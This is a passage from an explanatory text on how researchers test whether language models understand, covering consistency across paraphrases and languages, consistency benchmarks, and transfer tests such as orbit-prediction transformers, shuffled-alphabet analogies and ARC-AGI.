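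These scores may underestimate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean. But Erdős problems come mainly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. Success on them is weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics, and weaker still about other subjects. The benchmark also gives the models their questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results a proof depends on) is often "much more difficult than proving them".

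## Measuring consistency across paraphrases and languages

A model can give an answer that no training text contains and still depend on the exact words of the question. If it correctly works out a fall of 2.5 seconds in English but gets the same question wrong in Swedish, it is hard to say that it understands falling objects. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) measured consistency across wordings and languages, using an idea from the German philosopher Gottlob Frege.

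### Two names for Venus

In 1892, Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses, which is why "the morning star is the evening star" states a fact that people had to discover, while "the morning star is the morning star" is uninformative. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* repeats Frege's example from geometry. If a, b and c are the lines that join each corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side, all three cross at one point, so "the intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" have the same reference but different senses.

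Someone who knows that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus should give the same answer about its size under either name, while someone who thinks they are different objects may not. Ohmer and colleagues apply this standard to language models, using "sense" loosely for any rewording or translation. People can connect both names to one object by looking at the sky, but a model trained mostly on text can't. If its answers still agree across wordings, it may have connected them to something they have in common.

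### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model n questions and record its answers, r₁ to rₙ.
2. Have the same model paraphrase or translate every question.
3. Ask the model the new versions and record its answers, r₁* to rₙ*.
4. Score each pair of answers 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if they are not, and take the average.

In symbols,

C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*),

where f is the score for one pair. C is the model's multisense consistency, the share of items on which it gives equivalent answers to two versions of a question that it treats as having the same meaning. The correct answers don't appear in the formula. For questions about cities, Ohmer and colleagues used lists of equivalent names, so that "Berlin" in English matched "Berlino" in Italian.

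The model makes its own versions of each question because a disagreement between its answers is otherwise hard to interpret. If a human translator had written the Italian question, the model might have taken it to mean something slightly different from the English one, and two different answers would then be reasonable. That explanation doesn't apply if the model translated the question itself. The choice made a small difference in practice. When existing reference translations replaced the model's own translations of benchmark questions, consistency fell in six of seven comparisons, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

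Letting the model write the test can also make the test easier, because the model may change the wording too little. Native speakers noticed that the model's translations stayed close to the English. A model that changed only one word in each question would probably score very well, but that score would be weak evidence that it could handle a real paraphrase.

### Results for GPT-3.5

Ohmer and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. Some questions were about simple facts: sums of two numbers written in words, atomic numbers, Olympic medallists, writers' birth years and the cities where companies are headquartered. Others came from four benchmarks, including COPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two statements, and XNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers also asked the English questions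 twice in identical words to see how often the answers changed by chance.

| Task | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in German | Agreement between English and German | Agreement when the same English question is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company headquarters | 78.2% | 75.4% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| Writers' years of birth | 76.2% | 76.8% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| Olympic downhill medallists | 37.6% | 35.0% | 76.9% | 88.9% |
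| COPA | 84.4% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| XNLI | 43.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 96.0% |

On questions about the writers, accuracy was almost the same in both languages, yet nearly one answer in five changed. Paraphrasing a question in English could change even more answers than translating it. When the model reworded the questions about downhill medallists in English, its answers agreed only 61.5% of the time. For one medal from 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli when given the original wording and Karin Dedler when given the paraphrase.

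The researchers then looked for the causes of the inconsistency. Poor translation explained little of it, since keeping only the best-rated translations of the benchmark questions changed consistency by less than three points. On XNLI, most of the inconsistency came from translating the instructions. Agreement was 88.5% when only the sentences were in German but 57.9% when only the instructions were.

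Other checks suggested that GPT-3.5 had learned some facts separately in each language. It was always more consistent on questions it got right in English than on those it got wrong, as one would expect if it had learned the right answer twice from different texts. It also tended to do relatively well when the language matched the subject. For example, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4% higher in Dutch than its average across all five languages.

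### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency and accuracy limit each other. Suppose a model answers the same 100 yes/no questions in English and French and gets 80 right in each language. Let x be the number it gets right in both languages. It gets 80 − x right only in English and 80 − x right only in French, which leaves x − 60 wrong in both. Two wrong answers to the same yes/no question must match, so the model gives the same answer in both languages to x + (x − 60) = 2x − 60 questions.

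| Where the errors fall | Right in both | Right in one | Wrong in both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Independently in each language | 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% |
| Always on the same questions | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

An agreement of 68% is therefore no evidence that the model uses the same knowledge in both languages. Even 75% would be weak evidence, because some questions are hard in any language. Two unrelated models, one trained only on English and one only on French, would also tend to fail on the same questions, so their agreement would be a better baseline than 68%.

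If a model's accuracy differs between two languages, its answers cannot fully agree. GPT-3.5 got 99.4% of the sums right in English but only 19.2% in Swedish, a gap of 80.2 percentage points, so its answers could agree on at most 19.8% of the sums. They agreed on 19.4%, close to the maximum, so the low agreement was clearly due to GPT-3.5's poor arithmetic in Swedish.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. In an example from Ohmer and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Morocco answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The capital is Rabat, but both answers name the same city, so the pair scores 1 for consistency. The researchers regard shared mistakes as better evidence of shared knowledge than shared right answers, because a model is less likely to have learned the same mistake separately in each language. Marrakesh is a weak example because people might make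 that mistake in any language. If a model gave the same wrong birth year for an obscure Swedish novelist in five languages, a common source would be much more likely.

Even perfect agreement on right answers could come from separately stored answers. If LOOK-UP, the program with the table of falls, had a second table in French made from the same measurements, its answers in the two languages would agree for every time in the tables, even though nothing connected the tables. Ohmer and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their test can "primarily provide negative evidence."

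A steady total score is even weaker evidence. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested seven small models on sorting statements from medical research into four types, such as causes and mere correlations. Pythia-12B scored 23.1% on both the original sentences and their paraphrases, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Some newer measures also account for whether the answers are correct. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in another language. In the yes/no example, this share is 75%, 80% and 100% for the three rows of the table. Claims that the model gets wrong in both languages don't raise the share. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) groups pairs by whether they have two, one or no correct answers, then compares consistency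 within each group. This prevents a training method that only improves accuracy from appearing to improve consistency.

### Rewording questions for newer models

Earlier studies found large effects of wording. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), one measured a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. Part of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings and compared mechanical scoring with scoring by a language model judge. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the wordings was 28 points with mechanical scoring and half a point with the judge. Mechanical scoring had often marked right answers wrong because they weren't in the expected form.

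Gemma-2's individual answers were less stable than the half-point variation in its total score suggests. People checked its answers to 50 of the science questions, and 86% of those questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings. On the other 14%, the verdict changed with the wording, but these changes largely cancelled out in the total. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science benchmark, only 52% of the sampled questions had the same verdict throughout. Gemma-2 always chose its most probable next word in these tests, so random word choice doesn't explain the changes.

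Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two leading commercial models from 2025. They measured how far scores fell under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos, odd spacing and similar changes to the words lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it can probably do better than these figures. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made some questions easier by putting them into standard language.

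The same researchers report that changes of wording account for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results, and about half for most of the other models. A large share can simply mean that the benchmark is easy for the model. Suppose a model always gets eight of a benchmark's ten questions right and gets the other two right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 90%, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the two unstable questions contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 56% of it. If the model instead always got three of the eight stable questions wrong, its accuracy would fall to 60% and the total variance would rise to 0.24, so the same two unstable questions would contribute only 21%. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so their shares also include any random variation between runs.

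### Asking in another language

Models still performed differently across languages in 2026. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models on the same trivia questions in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled answers repeatedly from four open-weight models and also found that factual answers were unstable across languages.

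A model that answers a question correctly in one language may fail in another because it can't access the fact in that language, or because it can but is less sure of it. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tried to distinguish these causes. One of their questions, drawn from a Hindi document, asks when the organisation Kreeda Bharti began, which was 1992. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in Hindi but often wrongly in Hebrew. Its Hebrew answers scattered around 1992, as expected if the model was only less sure of the date. If it had no access to the fact in Hebrew, its guesses could have fallen almost anywhere.

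The researchers then collected ten answers per question in each language and compared the averages. They used questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of 12 languages. For about 90% of the questions, the averages were as close together as correct answers in different languages usually are. On a multiple-choice test that mixed five languages, the figure was about 95%. These percentages include questions where the languages already agreed, so they don't mean that 90% of the disagreements were noise. But the gap shrank steadily as they averaged more answers, which would not happen if the model held different beliefs in different languages.

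Testing only one answer per language can make a model look less consistent across languages than it is. GPT-5 answered Wikipedia-based questions correctly in both the original language and another given language only 50.9% of the time, though part of the shortfall comes from facts it didn't know in any language. Adding five translations to each question raised the figure to 54.8%. For the open model DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 23.7% to 35.7%.

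### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can get easy questions right every time. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layout or the order of clauses but require the same skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers collected six answers to each question from 18 models.

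Their strictest score is the probability that a model is right 16 times in a row, on four random answers to each of the four questions in a family. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(6, 4) = 15 is the number of ways to choose four answers from six. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A single mistake is expensive. If a model gives 23 right answers out of 24, one question has c = 5 and a chance of 5/15, so the whole family scores 33%.

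| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strict score, which requires all 16 tries at a question to be right. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

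When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of four questions, it usually did so on only one question and got the other three right all six times. It evidently had the skill but didn't always apply it. However, different models often failed on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a spatial puzzle, although reviewers had judged that it followed the same logic as the other variants. That variant was probably harder for models in a way that people didn't notice.

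This benchmark differs from multisense consistency because its variants can have different right answers and a model that is consistently wrong scores zero. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, so a model may have understood a question it got wrong. The nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with images. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

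The errors most relevant to understanding are less common than other errors. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a different key condition.

Kelly and colleagues also chose only questions that at least one model in a panel from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Refusals count as failures, and without them Claude Opus 5.5's strict score would have been 4.4 points higher.

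### What can spoil the test

A rewording may change the meaning, even when the model being tested wrote it. The original XNLI instructions asked GPT-3.5 whether a premise "entails" a hypothesis, but its own paraphrase asked whether the premise "supports" it. A wet street supports the claim that it has rained but doesn't entail it, since someone may have washed the street. The answers to the two versions agreed in only 56.3% of cases, and some of the disagreements may have been correct. Other rewordings keep the meaning only in some contexts. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* points out that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" can convey the same news, but "dog" can't always replace "chihuahua", since someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love other dogs.

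The right answer can also depend on who is asking. A model asked which number to call for an ambulance might reasonably answer 911 in English and 112 in German, because many people who ask in English live in the United States and most who ask in German live in Europe. The formula would count the difference as a failure. A tester can avoid the problem by naming the country in the question. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that comparing consistency across tasks may help separate cultural differences of this kind from unfounded ones.

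Random sampling causes disagreements that have nothing to do with wording. The repeated English questions show how common these are in English, but they may be more common in other languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found significantly more variation between runs in languages with less training data. A fair comparison of English and Swedish therefore needs repeated questions in Swedish as well. Making the model always choose its most probable next word removes this variation, but the answer it repeats can be wrong. Piratla and colleagues report that, with this setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash always dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986, six years out, whereas its answers under the normal setting averaged 1991.7.

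Consistency scores also depend on the number of languages tested. A model that is 80% accurate, with errors that are independent across languages, gives the same yes/no answer in two languages 68% of the time, but in all of 12 languages only about 7% of the time, so scores from studies with different numbers of languages are not comparable.

Weak command of a language can look like a lack of understanding, as with the chemistry professor who can't read Finnish. GPT-3.5 had a similar problem with sums in Swedish, and it also mistranslated at least one of the two numbers in 19% of them. Before concluding that a model doesn't understand, testers can check that it translates the questions accurately and can do simpler tasks in the language.

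Developers can also train a model to be consistent, which makes consistency less useful as evidence of understanding. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that improved consistency most did not carry over to questions the model had to answer in its own words. A version of reinforcement learning carried over best, and it seemed to make the model share more of its internal processing between languages. If a developer is known to have trained a model for consistency, testers should use languages and question formats that the training didn't include.

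### Would people pass?

People don't always give the same answer either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared people with nine models on questions about values. People gave the same answer across paraphrases about 85% of the time, while eight of the models always did. Their perfect scores don't show that these models understood the questions better than the people did. The ninth model, Scout, was also more stable than people when it answered the same personality question twice, with about 93% agreement. Yet it contradicted itself more often than people did, on about 21% of pairs of opposite statements.

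People also vary in their answers to questions that have a correct answer. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is if Ali is facing it and then turns right. When they were shown the questions they had got wrong again, their answers were only moderately consistent with their earlier ones. Experts' judgments vary too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers marking identical exams gave marks that differed by dozens of points, and later work in which examiners disagreed with their own earlier marks.

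Nobody knows how people would do on the strict score in Humanity's First Exam, because Kelly and colleagues tested them only on the original questions, once each. They answered 90.8% correctly, less than the best models scored on a single try, though they had no calculators and probably made careless mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would be right 16 times in a row only 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since someone who has solved a puzzle once can usually solve it again.

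There is better evidence that people connect meanings across languages. Ohmer and colleagues cite research on bilinguals and second-language learners that supports the view that people store words separately for each language but share the meanings. A person who knows both languages well may still slip, but the slips should depend little on the language of the question. The fairest way to set a passing grade would therefore be to have bilingual people answer the same questions in both languages, and to repeat some questions in the same language to measure how often they slip. A model would meet the consistency criterion if changing the language added no more disagreement to its answers than to the bilingual people's answers.

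## Measuring transfer to conditions unlike training

A model can answer a question about a two-second fall correctly in every wording and language, and still get it wrong when the fall lasts ten seconds or happens on the Moon. To apply the transfer criterion, a tester has to decide what to change and by how much, then show that the new condition is unlike the training data.

### Choosing what to change

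*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language-processing systems, introduced GenBench, a classification of distribution shifts. It uses p(x), the probability of each input x, and p(y|x), the probability of each output y given that input. Training and test data can differ in either or both. The examples below are for a model trained on falls of one to three seconds on Earth.

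| Type of shift | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | A fall of 10 seconds on Earth |
| Label shift | The right output for a given input | A fall of 2 seconds on the Moon |
| Full shift | Both | A fall of 10 seconds on the Moon |

GenBench has two more labels for studies that don't fit these types. One is for multiple shifts, such as when the data change between pre-training and fine-tuning and again between fine-tuning and the test. The other is for assumed shifts, where researchers believe the test differs from the training data but haven't checked. Most tests of commercial models fall under the second label.

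The Moon example shows that the type of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the question is only "How far does an object fall in two seconds?", nothing in the input indicates that the tester means the Moon. A fair test has to mention the Moon's gravity or give some examples of falls there, but that changes the input too.

Testers therefore often describe a shift by how it changes the task. They can change the inputs or the rules, as in the table, or make the problem longer or more complex, for instance by adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. That test has led to a dispute of its own. Testers can also change the field to see whether knowledge acquired for one purpose works for another.

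The size of the change matters as well. The improved version of LOOK-UP, which draws a straight line through the two nearest rows of its table, gets steadily worse beyond its last row at three seconds:

| Length of fall | LOOK-UP's answer | Correct distance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 68.6 m | 78.4 m | 13% |
| 6 seconds | 117.6 m | 176.4 m | 33% |
| 10 seconds | 215.6 m | 490 m | 56% |

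A tester who tested only at four seconds might attribute the error to imprecise measurements. Testing at several distances from the training range shows that the error grows with distance, as expected from a rule that approximates the correct one only near the training cases.

### Knowing that a condition is unseen

Testing transfer requires a new kind of case, not just a new question. It is hard to show that a kind of case is new to a model trained on much of the web, because someone has probably written about almost any kind of problem a tester can think of.

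Keeping the test questions secret guards against copies in the training data, but not against training on similar questions. Changing the rules so that the familiar answer becomes wrong protects better, at least until people publish examples with changed rules. The most reliable method is to train a model from scratch on data the researchers have chosen.

### A model trained on planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this method to test whether a model that could predict the positions of planets had acquired Newton's law of gravitation. The history of astronomy suggested the experiment. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

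F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as the fall of an apple.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded where everything was at intervals of a week or six months. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 steps. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens.

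The model passed the usual test on held-out data. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then changed the task from predicting positions to predicting forces. They fine-tuned the model on the orbits of our own solar system, with the correct force given at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger version, they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They repeated the search on five random samples of predictions and got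 five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8,569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not depend on distance.

To check that the test could be passed, the researchers gave the same force data to a very simple method that looks up the two most similar known cases. This method, which they call an oracle, received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples.

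The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the transformer had to infer the masses from the orbits, and a small planet's mass barely affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two correct force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change within a system, so the model should be able to work out the other forces from these values and the distance. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, but the resulting law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

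Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set. Perhaps no short formula fits the model's predictions, and the search returns a different poor fit each time. Either way, the model had not transferred Newton's law to the new task.

### Testing a model's assumptions

A model might fail to predict forces because of something peculiar to forces, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses to go beyond its data. Suppose two people know only that an object falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two. One assumes a straight line and predicts 34.3 metres for three seconds, while the other assumes that distance grows with the square of time and predicts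 44.1. Because they have the same data, the difference between their predictions reveals their different assumptions.

For the orbit model, the test had five steps:

1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the answers are a different simple function of the true state of the solar system, as Newtonian mechanics describes it.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
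3. Have all 100 copies make predictions for the same new orbits.
4. For every pair of orbits, measure how similarly the copies treat them.
5. Compare the result with that of an oracle that receives the true state.

The measure in step 4 is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²],

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two orbits, m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and E is the average over all the datasets. A value close to zero means that the copies consistently give the two orbits similar answers. A model that relied on Newtonian mechanics would do this when the orbits had similar states, and not otherwise. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

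The researchers used a simpler version of the probe on the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.70 for treating different sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. It tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, so it seems to have learned just enough about the board to play legally.

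A model can score low on this probe and still transfer some of what it learned. An untrained copy of the transformer scored higher for telling boards apart, at 0.84, than the copy trained on Othello games. Yet when both copies learned to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the trained copy reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. The games had evidently taught the model something about the board that it could use for a new task, even though its knowledge was incomplete.

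### Two replies to the orbit study

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens, which made neighbouring positions unrelated symbols, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

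Liu and colleagues built a simplified version that worked with ordinary coordinates, and varied how many past positions the model could use. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one. When the model could use only two positions, the researchers could read off the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it could use 100, they could read off the force less precisely (about 0.9), but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). The 100-position model had learned to predict from the shape of the orbit, as in Kepler's account, instead of from the force, as in Newton's. It predicted orbits more accurately than the two-position model, even though its knowledge was less general. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in conditions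 outside its training data.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that testing a model by fine-tuning it can destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In experiments on fluids and orbits, they left the models unaltered and trained only a linear formula to estimate physical quantities from the models' internal activity. They then tested the estimates under conditions outside the training range, such as heavier or lighter stars. In some cases the estimates had correlations above 0.90 with the true values, and they reproduced the way gravity weakens with the square of distance. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. In the orbit experiment, the fine-tuned model had lost information about speed and distance and relied on constants such as mass.

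This is good evidence that the orbit model contained more physics than Vafa and colleagues found, but weaker evidence that the model could use this physics. On an ability-based account of understanding, a model that loses its knowledge of distance as soon as it is trained on a new task has failed a reasonable test of transfer, though the result is much more favourable to it on a model-based account.

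Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without labelling those ten values as forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor, even though Newton's law was certainly in all three models' training data. The trial used only five solar systems and the models are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a model can learn a law and still fail to recognise a case of it.

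### Taxi routes in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a much smaller shift. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers forced the models to take detours, they often failed to find a route. The street map reconstructed from the models' directions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

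The paper uses a game to explain why nearly perfect accuracy on the next turn can hide such an incoherent map. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. To find out whether a program tracks the position, a tester must examine longer sequences of moves. Similarly, two routes to the same corner should allow the same onward journeys, so a model that has learned the map should treat them as equivalent.

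### Separating the shift from difficulty

As with memorisation, a tester has to subtract the effect of difficulty. This takes a third group of questions, which are familiar in kind but as hard as the shifted ones. Suppose a model has these scores:

| Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar, ordinary difficulty | 90% |
| Familiar, as hard as the shifted questions | 85% |
| Shifted | 72% |

The total fall is 18 points. Difficulty accounts for 5 of them, which leaves

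(90 − 72) − (90 − 85) = 18 − 5 = 13 points

for the shift. The 90% cancels out, so the estimate is just 85 − 72. With 200 questions in each group, its margin of error is 1.96 × √((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.72 × 0.28)/200), or about 8 points, so the effect of the shift could be anything from 5 to 21.

The estimate also assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. If the tester chose familiar questions that are too easy, and the model would have scored 78% on a properly matched group, the shift accounts for only 6 points. Using human performance to match difficulty, as was done for GSM1k, may not be enough, because questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

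### Analogies in altered alphabets

The difficulty of measuring transfer is central to a dispute about letter-string analogies. If "abc" changes to "abd", what does "ijk" change to? Most people say "ijl", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. GPT-3 did well on such puzzles, but its training data contained the alphabet in its usual order many times.

*Response* (2023) gave GPT-3 and human volunteers puzzles in a fictional alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z. If "xyl" changes to "xyk", then "wbf" should change to "wbz". Someone who reverts to the ordinary alphabet would answer "wbg". The human results served to check that the altered puzzles were reasonable.

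Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell extended the test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new places and used alphabets of symbols. People remained about as accurate as before, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. The models usually gave the right answer when asked which letter came before or after another in the fictional alphabet, so misreading the instructions alone does not explain their errors.

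*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replied that GPT-4 did badly because a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, and GPT-4 counts poorly. GPT-4 solved the puzzles at roughly the human level when it could write and run code to count positions, and did significantly worse when it couldn't. If this is right, the two alphabets were about equally hard for people, but the shuffled one was harder for GPT-4, and that difficulty largely explains its lower scores, rather than the shift away from its training data. The explanation is most convincing for puzzles that skip letters, because finding the very next letter takes little counting, and Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could do it.

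All the models in that exchange are obsolete, but *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026) still treats it as an open question whether success on such tasks comes from reasoning about relations or from learned statistical patterns. The test has also become weaker, because researchers have published many worked examples of analogies in shuffled alphabets since 2023. The alphabet has 26! possible orders, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so a tester can always find one that no training data contain. But the kind of puzzle would still be familiar to a model trained on those examples.

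### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can obtain almost any skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program trained on billions of chess positions may be unable to learn a simple card game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given how much it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed.

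François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns tasks unlike those it was trained on. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games require only basic knowledge and that people can solve all of them. Testers can compare players' efficiency by counting their actions. A player who finishes a level in 20 moves has learned its rules with less experience than one who needs 2,000.

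Until recently, the ARC-AGI tests were among the best evidence that AI systems transfer poorly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

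By late 2026 the leading systems had nearly solved all three versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2, released in November, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on December 4.

The highest ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how the tester connects the model to the game. In the standard set-up, the model can choose notes to carry forward. With an adapter from the model's developer, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories.

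| Model | Standard set-up | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The disagreement over set-ups began in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under official conditions that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The standard set-up is better for ranking models, but the adapter scores are at least as relevant to a claim about transfer, because keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no outside information about the game.

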